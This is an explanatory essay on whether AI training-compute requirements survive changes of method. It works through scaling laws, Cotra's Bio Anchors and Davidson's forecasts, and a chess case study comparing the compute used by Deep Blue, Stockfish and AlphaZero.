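# Whether compute requirements for AI carry over across paradigm shifts

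## What does it mean for a compute requirement to carry over?

Compute, the computation used to build an AI system, is one of the few inputs to AI progress that people can count, and many forecasts start from it. A forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to build a system with some future ability, then works out the date when a laboratory could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, is the best-known attempt. The compute estimate is based on the methods of its day, and AI researchers have changed methods several times. Hand-written search programs gave way to neural networks that learn from examples, and more recently to large networks that first learn to predict text and then learn further by trial and reward. If the next change alters how much compute the ability takes, the forecast date will change too.

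### Counting compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a system. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe two ways to estimate it. The first is to count operations. Passing an example forward through a network takes a known number of FLOP, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, takes about twice as many. Training compute is therefore about three times the FLOP of one forward pass, multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. The second is to multiply training time by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which they often assume is 0.3.

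*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter rule for language models. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its GPT-4 (2023).

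Inference compute is what the finished system uses each time it runs, for example per chess move or per answer. Developers can often improve performance by adding either training compute or inference compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training. Prompting a model to work through a problem step by step needed no extra training, and on many benchmarks it helped more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate solutions helped more on a mathematics benchmark than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but used 200 times as much inference compute. A forecaster who tracks only training compute would record both techniques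 as large falls in the compute requirement. Tracking only training compute can still be reasonable. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did so in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* because they were more interested in which systems people could produce at all than in how much compute those systems took to run.

### A requirement belongs to a method

A compute requirement is the least compute with which a given method reaches a given capability, so it is defined only for a particular method. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) makes this explicit for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. One of its test cases is StarPilot, a simple shooting game in which the score does not rise smoothly with training. Reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but getting from there to 15 or 20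 takes little more. The paper therefore replaces the score with the minimum compute needed to reach it using a network of any size from a given family, and calls the result intrinsic performance. The same StarPilot score would correspond to a different amount of compute for a different family of networks.

The least compute that would suffice is hard to know in practice, because researchers know only how much their most efficient run so far has used. When Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers, they smoothed the schedule by which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) shrinks during training. This small change often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final performance. So even within one paradigm, a measured requirement is an upper bound on the true one.

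Once researchers have trained a method at many sizes they can fit a scaling law, a curve that relates the model's error to its training compute. A common form is

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. E is the irreducible error, which no amount of training removes (nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty), and the second term is the reducible error. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible error falls. With an exponent of 0.10, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the compute. From such a curve a forecaster can read the requirement for error levels that nobody has reached yet, as long as the method stays the same and the curve keeps its shape.

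### What counts as a paradigm shift

The term "paradigm shift" comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. *Programming Paradigms, Turing Completeness and Computational Thinking* (2020) summarises Kuhn's strict sense of a paradigm as a unified body of theory and practice that dominates alone until another displaces it. The paper concludes that the "paradigms" of computer programming don't qualify, because several coexist. AI fits Kuhn's scheme loosely at best. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies it to sixty years of the field, but grants that AI aims to build something, while a natural science aims to describe the world. One of the shifts it identifies happened because acquiring the knowledge that systems then depended on had become a bottleneck. Other writers use the term much more broadly. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review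 of research on crowdsourcing, counts prompting large pretrained models as a source of paradigm shifts.

For compute forecasts, the useful sense of "paradigm" is a broad way of building AI systems, such as hand-written search, neural networks trained on labelled data, or pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning. Some changes are still hard to classify. From 2017 the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, displaced an older design called the LSTM. Both are neural networks that learn to predict text, which suggests an improvement within a paradigm. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this change had by far the largest effect on compute of all the changes to language-model training it examined. There is no agreed rule for deciding whether it was a paradigm shift. We can still compare the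 compute requirements of two methods, since that takes only a common test and a curve of performance against compute for each.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues introduced the standard measure, the compute-equivalent gain. A researcher trains a model as efficiently as possible with compute C and measures its performance before and after applying an improvement. The researcher then estimates the compute C′ that the unimproved method would have needed to reach the higher performance. The gain is the ratio C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the old method would have needed five times the compute.

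Gundlach and colleagues turned this single number into a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A forecaster who has estimated that the old method requires compute C can divide C by f(C) to get the requirement for the new method. When f(C) equals 1, the estimate doesn't change.

A gain can differ greatly between capabilities. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's method of training a model to follow human instructions had a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following itself, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. A shift can therefore make the forecast for one capability wrong without affecting the forecast for a related one.

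### Four possible outcomes

A new method may leave the compute requirement unchanged, so that f(C) is 1 at every scale. The old estimate then carries over in the simplest sense.

A paradigm shift may instead change the compute requirement by a constant factor. If the new method needs a third of the compute for a small model, it also needs a third for a very large one. A small experiment is then enough to measure the factor, and the old estimate still carries over once it is divided by three.

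The factor may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which a new method is worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the difference using a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, where a constant gain shifts the line and a scale-dependent gain can change its slope. To tell which kind of gain they have, researchers must run both methods at a baseline budget and again at a larger one, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) proposes. The method that is better at large scale may well be worse at small scale. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this with ordinary algorithms, where one whose running time grows linearly with problem size can be slower on small problems than one whose running time grows quadratically, if the first has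 a large fixed overhead.

Finally, the old method may have been unable to reach the capability with any amount of compute. Its performance levels off short of the target, and the gain is undefined or, loosely, infinite. Falling costs are not evidence against such a ceiling. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% gets cheaper every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. Some cases fall between this outcome and a large finite gain. Hernandez and Brown guess that a 2013 game-learning program, simply scaled up, could easily have needed a thousand times as much compute or more to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. Brute-force search would have needed astronomically more, and they doubt that such numbers mean much. They recommend studying the whole scaling curve in these cases.

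### A worked example

Suppose two methods compete on the same task, and let c be training compute in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. The old method's reducible error is 2c^(−0.08) and the new method's is 2c^(−0.10). At c = 1 both have a reducible error of 2, so a researcher who compared them at that scale would find them equally accurate.

Solving each formula for c gives the compute needed to reach a target error e. The old method needs (2/e)^12.5 units and the new one needs (2/e)^10. The gain is the first divided by the second, (2/e)^2.5, which grows as e gets smaller.

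| Target error | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Gain | Gain if the old curve flattens at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.79 × 10¹⁸ | 1.02 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | 3.36 × 10²² | 1.05 × 10²¹ | 32 | about 1 billion |
| 0.25 | 1.94 × 10²⁶ | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 181 | infinite |

The gain as a function of the old method's compute is f(c) = c^0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.6. The small difference between the two exponents is enough to raise the gain from 1 (a tie) to 181.

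The only change in the last column is that the old method's error is now 0.4 + 1.6c^(−0.08), which still starts at 2 but never falls below 0.4. Reaching an error of 0.5 would take about 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 50,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, and no amount of compute would reach 0.25.

This case can mislead a forecaster because the curve looks ordinary early on. Between c = 1 and c = 1,000, the error falls from 2 to about 1.32, and a plain power law with an exponent of 0.06 and no floor fits that range to within one percent. Extrapolating that power law gives an error of 0.25 at roughly 10³⁰ FLOP. The forecaster would conclude that the method could reach the target with an extremely large amount of compute, when in fact it never could.

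### Why effective compute describes a shift but does not predict one

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by 25, the efficiency gain they had measured in image classification over those years, to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this estimate speculative and suggest interpreting it by imagining that researchers had scaled up their 2012 models, with more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until the models reached the capabilities of 2018.

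After a shift, someone can always do this sum. Measure what the new system achieves, ask how much compute the old method would have needed for it, and credit the difference to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens the procedure to the Solow residual, the share of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more capital or labour and so put down to productivity. In the conventional model capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Nobody observes A directly. It is whatever number makes the equation come out right, which is why no shift can contradict the equation, and also why the equation gives no hint of what A will be after the next one. (Where the old method has a ceiling, A is simply infinite.)

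Many forecasters extrapolate the past growth of A, but that growth rate depends partly on the baseline they choose. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use a design called mixture of experts. The gain from these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but on the estimate they adopt, it stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. The growth rate also depends on the performance target. In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to image classifiers, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halves about every three weeks.

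*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. While compute keeps growing, A appears to improve steadily. If compute stops growing, capability stalls however good the algorithms become. A forecaster who had seen only the years of growth could not tell this case from one in which algorithms improve regardless of scale.

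In the worked example, a forecaster who lives before the new method could measure the first curve perfectly and still not be able to infer from it that the new exponent would be 0.10. If the new exponent were 0.09, the gain at an error of 0.25 would be 18, and if it were 0.11, the gain would be about 1,200. Gundlach and colleagues could fit exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer because both designs existed and they could train them side by side.

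Reinforcement learning researchers have met a smaller version of the same problem. Intrinsic performance is defined to rise in step with compute, so researchers cannot use it to predict how well a larger run will play. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses a variant of the Elo rating, which measures the strength of chess players. This rating rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, regularly enough to extrapolate over a factor of up to 100. The extrapolation works because the rating, unlike intrinsic performance, is not itself a quantity of compute, and because the extrapolation follows the curve of a method that researchers had already trained.

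## How do compute-based forecasts allow for new paradigms?

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, written for Open Philanthropy, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The compute needed to train it falls as methods improve, while the compute a developer can afford rises as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is when a developer can first afford the compute required. Scott Alexander's 2022 guide to the model, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

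### From the brain to a training requirement

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) starts by estimating that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She guesses that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times that, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thinking. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra expects that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. That implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and she centres her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

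She then converts size into training compute:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per second of thinking and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, which grows with the model's size. H is the effective horizon, roughly how long the model must act before it learns how well it did. For a model learning to write grammatical English, H is close to the time it takes to produce one word. For a skill that can be judged only after a long project, H could be years. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty, and changing H alone moves her median requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

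She splits this approach into short, medium and long horizons and adds three other anchors. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. The evolution anchor uses the computation all animal brains have performed since neurons appeared. The genome anchor assumes that a transformative model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, on the idea that evolution searched for compact genomes that build large brains.

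| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Halving time of the requirement | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

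The weights on the anchors add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, Cotra reserves the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra forecasts how much compute developers will be able to afford. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expects the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She projects that the largest training budget will reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of GDP.

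Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the requirement has fallen to about 5 × 10³³ FLOP by 2025, which is still 13 million times the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that $1 billion buys that year. Affordable compute grows by a factor of 1.87 a year and the requirement shrinks by a factor of 1.41, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.64 a year. Affordable compute reaches the requirement about 17 years later, in 2042, or slightly after that because the limits on budgets and on algorithmic improvement both start to take effect around then.

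### Where a new paradigm would enter

Cotra's forecast distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress (passage reprinted in Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten). Incremental progress is the steady gain from better architectures and learning algorithms. "Breakthrough" progress takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". The model includes a rate only for incremental progress. Cotra deliberately left out breakthroughs because she doesn't think transformative AI needs one.

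Even for the incremental rate, she wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had thought about this input the least of her four main ones. She started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found for image classifiers and lengthened it to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a model that nobody has trained yet.

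The limits in the last column of the table matter more for paradigm shifts. Under the short-horizon anchor, the compute requirement can never fall by more than a factor of 100, which rules out a new method that needs a thousandth of the compute. If the requirement halved every three years, it would reach that limit in about 20 years.

The spread of anchors makes up for some of this. A method that learned as efficiently as a child would bring the requirement close to the lifetime anchor, and one that searched over compact programs would resemble the genome anchor. A training method that got useful feedback sooner would shorten the horizon, and Cotra discusses several ways researchers might do this. She also describes training a customer-service model by having it predict internet text, then imitate transcripts of calls, then learn by reinforcement from people's ratings. Developers later trained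 chatbots in much this way, so her idea of what 2020 techniques could do already included that change of method.

But Cotra sets aside a 10% probability for requirements above all her anchors and nothing comparable for requirements below them. The lifetime anchor, her lowest, gets only 5%. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP during childhood, only a little more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and she reduces the probability of requirements that low. That is reasonable for existing methods, since training runs of nearly that size had not produced anything transformative, but those runs are much weaker evidence about a method that nobody has tried.

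Cotra recognises the problem and counts routes that need less compute, which she has not modelled, as a reason her probabilities might be too low. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, also allows for an algorithmic breakthrough that brings transformative AI much sooner, while noting that unlearnable tasks could delay it. Neither quantifies these adjustments. In a related criticism quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the model's range of dates is too narrow because it treats algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of compute prices as single fixed values. A wide distribution for algorithmic progress would have let Cotra give a large unexpected gain some probability without specifying its cause.

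### Davidson's model inherits the requirement

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop to this framework. AI systems that can do part of AI research speed up progress in algorithms and hardware, which leads to better AI systems. Davidson bases his estimate of the compute needed to automate everything on Bio Anchors. Astral Codex Ten gives this estimate as 10³⁵ FLOP, while the interactive version of the model uses 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

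Davidson derives the requirements for less capable AI from that figure. His central estimate is that AI able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, needs 10,000 times less effective compute than AI able to do all of them. An error in the inherited requirement therefore shifts the intermediate milestones too. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, AI starts speeding up research later, and the feedback loop can't shorten that delay because it hasn't started yet.

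In a talk in April 2023, he said he was "assuming something like the current paradigm is going to lead to human-level AI", and he expected better and more efficient transformers. Kannegieter, who reviewed the model, quotes its premise that "2020-era algorithms are powerful enough to reach AGI" (artificial general intelligence), given enough compute. Kannegieter himself thinks the field is a major breakthrough or two away from AI that can reason abstractly, and that models would need less data and compute after those breakthroughs.

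How much the premise excludes depends on what "current paradigm" means. If it means ever larger language models trained to predict text, the premise excludes a lot. If it means deep learning in general, the premise allows new architectures and new kinds of reinforcement learning, provided their combined effect stays near the long-run trend. The equations fit the broader meaning better because they use effective compute, which rises in the same way whether an efficiency gain comes from many small refinements or one new method. Neither meaning covers a period in which scaling stops helping and researchers must look for a missing idea, because in the model more research effort always produces more progress.

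### How the growth assumptions compared with the data

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data collected by Epoch AI. According to Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was about 10.7-fold, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. (Epoch AI also estimates that better training techniques and data reduce development costs threefold each year.) Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices. Most of their error was in algorithms, which they assumed would improve about 30% a year, while the data showed about 200%.

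The figure of 3.6 for the growth forecasters expected is probably too high. Alexander gives the same number for measured physical compute, and Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.3 to 2.6, depending on the anchor. Crox's own comparison lists about 2.5 for Davidson's original settings. The forecasters therefore probably underestimated growth by more than the two headline figures suggest.

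Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, and he takes this as a sign that the approach was sound except for one or two inputs. The faster growth rates account for only part of the change, moving full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. He got the lower figure by estimating that the leading systems of 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and then applying Davidson's estimate of the distance from partial to full automation.

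The early date therefore depends on a requirement re-estimated from language models rather than from the brain. An advantage is that the new estimate starts from systems that exist. But the 2.5% is a judgement (Crox also tries 1% and 10%), and how far those systems still have to go is as uncertain as before. Nobody has yet built the system whose compute requirement Cotra was estimating, so the data can correct her growth rates but can't show whether any of her anchors was right.

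Crox treats reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps, as possibly changing how fast effective compute grows but not how much is required. If they raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, effective compute would grow about 36-fold a year, assuming the measured hardware trend continues.

### What a thousandfold error does to the date

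Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the estimated compute requirement is wrong by a factor of k. The forecast date is then wrong by ln k / ln g years. For a thousandfold error and 3.6-fold annual growth, that is 6.91 / 1.28, or 5.4 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it is 2.9 years.

| Error in the requirement | Growth of 2.5 a year | Growth of 3.6 a year | Growth of 10.7 a year |
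|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 million-fold | 17.6 years | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |

The last row shows the gap between Cotra's short and long horizons. An error that large moves the date by less than seven years at the measured rate. This helps explain why forecasters who disagree greatly about the requirement can still predict similar decades. In 2022, Alexander substituted his own weights on the anchors, spending limit and rates of progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, though some of his changes offset others.

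The calculation depends on growth continuing. If budgets reach a limit and growth drops back from 10.7 to 2.5 times per year, a thousandfold underestimate of the compute required again makes the forecast 7.5 years too early. The calculation also gives no date if present methods level off below the target.

Forecasters also risk counting the same gain twice. At threefold a year, ordinary algorithmic progress cuts the compute requirement a thousandfold in 6.3 years. The historical data behind such rates already include major changes of method, such as the move to transformers. A forecaster who applies the historical rate and then divides the requirement by another thousand for the next paradigm needs a reason to think that the next shift will be larger than those already in the trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of Bio Anchors, expected a shift that would not fit such a trend at all.

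### Forecasts without a compute requirement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies in its 2026 forecasts on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, how much they speed up coding, and the revenue of AI companies. Compute still matters as a cause of progress, but the forecasters don't have to estimate from the brain how much would be enough. They can take all three measurements on whatever kind of system is leading at the time, so a change of paradigm doesn't make them obsolete.

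METR, a research organisation, measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A forecaster must still choose a threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI could seriously begin to improve itself once it handled tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. That range covers perhaps two or three doublings of task length, far less than the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. However, the true uncertainty is wider, because a score on METR's tasks may not correspond to the same length of work in a real company.

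A new paradigm can still upset a forecast that extrapolates task length, because it can change how fast task length grows. Astral Codex Ten describes the METR trend steepening around 2024, when developers began letting models use more compute while answering. Cotra's model had no input that would have reflected that change. Anyone extrapolating task length could see it within months, but not in advance, and their new, steeper forecasts assumed that no further change of method would alter the trend again.

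## How much compute did expert chess need under each method?

Chess is a useful test case because programmers have reached the same level of play by very different methods. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining enormous numbers of positions. Over the next two decades, desktop programs came to search far more selectively and became much stronger. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat the best of those programs. Whether each new method needed more or less compute depends on what one counts.

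### The rating scale

Elo ratings turn game results into numbers. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game (one point for a win, half for a draw) is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. *Game Intelligence* takes 2,500 as the usual threshold for grandmaster play, and Kasparov was rated about 2,850 in 1997.

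A rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings in the same pool of players. The 2,500 threshold comes from games between humans. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rate programs against other programs. Lichess, a free chess site, uses a related system with a mean rating of 1,525, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). The same player's ratings on these scales could differ by hundreds of points.

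### Fast search

A classical chess program searches through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each sequence with an evaluation function and picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. Alpha-beta pruning skips sequences that cannot affect the choice.

Deep Blue played expert chess using 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips, which together examined about 200 million positions per second, or about 36 billion in a three-minute move. The general-purpose processors reached 11.4 billion FLOP per second on a standard benchmark, but this figure is a poor measure of the machine's computing power because the chess chips did most of the computation in special-purpose circuits.

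Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, and IBM's team set its weights by analysing thousands of master games. But in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke considers its algorithms simple by today's standards and attributes its strength to computing power. Later programs needed much less speed. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a two-core computer that examined only 8 million positions per second.

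### Refined search on old computers

Stockfish 8, released in 2016, is the mature form of this approach. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The program plays out any pending captures, then scores the position as a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It searches promising lines more deeply and cuts others short, for example when a side would still be doing well after passing its turn.

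Hippke estimated how well Stockfish 8 would have played on old computers. He ran about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower versions of itself and older engines, then matched each speed to the processors of a given year. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at tournament settings and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop computer. It matched Kasparov's level at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a 1994 desktop processor. Hippke estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more compute, compared with the desktop programs of earlier years.

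He repeated the experiment in 2021 for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time counting positions directly. He started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3,302, which corresponds to about 17.5 million positions per move, and repeatedly played the program against a copy with half the thinking time.

| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
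| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Interpolating between these values gives about 20,000 positions per move for Stockfish 8 to reach 2,500 and 83,000 to reach 2,850. Deep Blue examined over 400,000 times the latter number. The exact ratio is uncertain because the ratings come from different pools, but even if CCRL ratings were 300 points too high, the ratio would be about 47,000.

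In this second version, Hippke dated the hardware Stockfish 8 needs to reach Kasparov's level to 1997 instead of 1994, about nine years before ordinary desktop programs reached that level. His benchmarks would also support an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move that CCRL's time limit allows. In the table, that many positions corresponds to a rating of almost 3,000. Hippke warns of errors of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. In the original experiment, he also gave the program a gigabyte of memory, far more than a mid-1990s home computer had.

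### The old engine on a new computer

These experiments show how little compute the new program needs, but the compute-equivalent gain depends on how much the old one would need to match it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked for that reverse test, and Hippke tried it in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He ran Rebel 6, a strong engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This shows that Rebel was much weaker, but the size of the gap can't be measured when one side always loses.

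Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times faster over the same period, which would have closed 30 to 50% of the rating gap. Hippke therefore credits better algorithms with the other 50 to 70%. He tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less and assumed the result would hold for longer ones.

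The range of 30 to 50% arises because the rating gap between these two versions depends on their opponents. It is 631 points when the Stockfish team tests versions against each other, but only 379 on CCRL, against many different engines. Hippke's table also comes from matches between copies of one program. If those matches exaggerate the points lost at each halving of compute, Stockfish 8 needs even less compute for grandmaster play than the table suggests.

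Commenters also suggested that programmers may have tuned modern engines to modern computers. Hippke replied that developers have reason to make their engines play well in long competition games, but test most changes in very short ones, because they need thousands of games to detect a small improvement. In both, engines search millions of positions per move. He thought nobody tunes an engine for much smaller searches. If so, Stockfish 8's results at 1990s speeds understate what modern ideas could have achieved on those machines, and a 1990s engine is at a disadvantage on modern hardware, which its programmers never had.

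The gain would then depend on the amount of compute, and results for another engine suggest that it does. When positions per move were cut 64-fold, from roughly 4 million to between 60,000 and 70,000, Houdini 3 lost about 710 points and Stockfish 8 lost about 470. Testing these two programs on a slow computer could therefore give quite a different estimate of the progress between them than testing them on a fast one.

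### Search guided by a trained network

AlphaZero replaces the handcrafted evaluation with a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. These outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many lines from the current position. The search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and which have not yet been tried often, then averages the evaluations along each branch. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the largest error through to the final choice.

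Neither half of this design had been enough on its own in earlier programs. Programs that used Monte Carlo search without a strong network were much weaker than alpha-beta programs, and alpha-beta programs with neural evaluations could not compete with those that used faster, handcrafted evaluations. Giraffe, a 2015 program that trained its network through self-play, reached the level of an international master, one title below grandmaster.

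In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. The match settings may have handicapped Stockfish, which had to spend the same time on every move and had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions while running 64 processor threads. In a longer match under better conditions, which DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

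In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, about 900 times as many, but AlphaZero did far more arithmetic per position. A later version of its network has 27.6 million parameters and applies nearly all of them at each of the 64 squares. At two operations per parameter, one evaluation takes about 3.5 billion operations. Stockfish 8 needs only about 3,000 processor cycles per position, judging by its speed in Hippke's benchmarks. If each cycle performs about one operation, then at one minute per move AlphaZero used about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per move, over a thousand times Stockfish's roughly 1.3 × 10¹³.

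This comparison exaggerates the compute AlphaZero needed to match Stockfish, because AlphaZero was the stronger player. In the 2018 paper, it still beat Stockfish with a tenth as much thinking time. Even then, it would have used roughly a hundred times as many operations. But it ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which do this kind of arithmetic very cheaply. The difference in hardware cost would therefore be much smaller than the difference in operations.

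### Counting the training run

Stockfish 8's developers tuned its weights manually and automatically, without a training run in the modern sense. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for nine hours to generate these games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network.

The published settings are enough for a rough estimate of the training compute. During self-play AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took 40 milliseconds. If each of the 5,000 chips handled one game at a time, they produced about 4 billion moves in nine hours, or 92 per game, counting both sides. That is a plausible length for a chess game. Four billion moves with 800 simulations each come to about 3.2 trillion network evaluations. At 3.5 billion operations per evaluation, self-play took about 1.1 × 10²² operations. Adjusting the network's parameters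 added less than 1%. (First-generation TPUs use 8-bit whole numbers, so these are not strictly FLOP.)

With this much compute, AlphaZero could have played about 650,000 moves at match settings, or Stockfish could have played over 800 million. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, so reaching Stockfish's level took at most about 5 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching grandmaster level took less, but it is unclear how much less.

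AlphaZero used more operations during play than Stockfish, even though it searched almost a thousand times fewer positions. Including its training run makes AlphaZero's total larger still. Stockfish's total also omits the large numbers of test games its developers used to decide which changes to keep.

### Networks inside and without search

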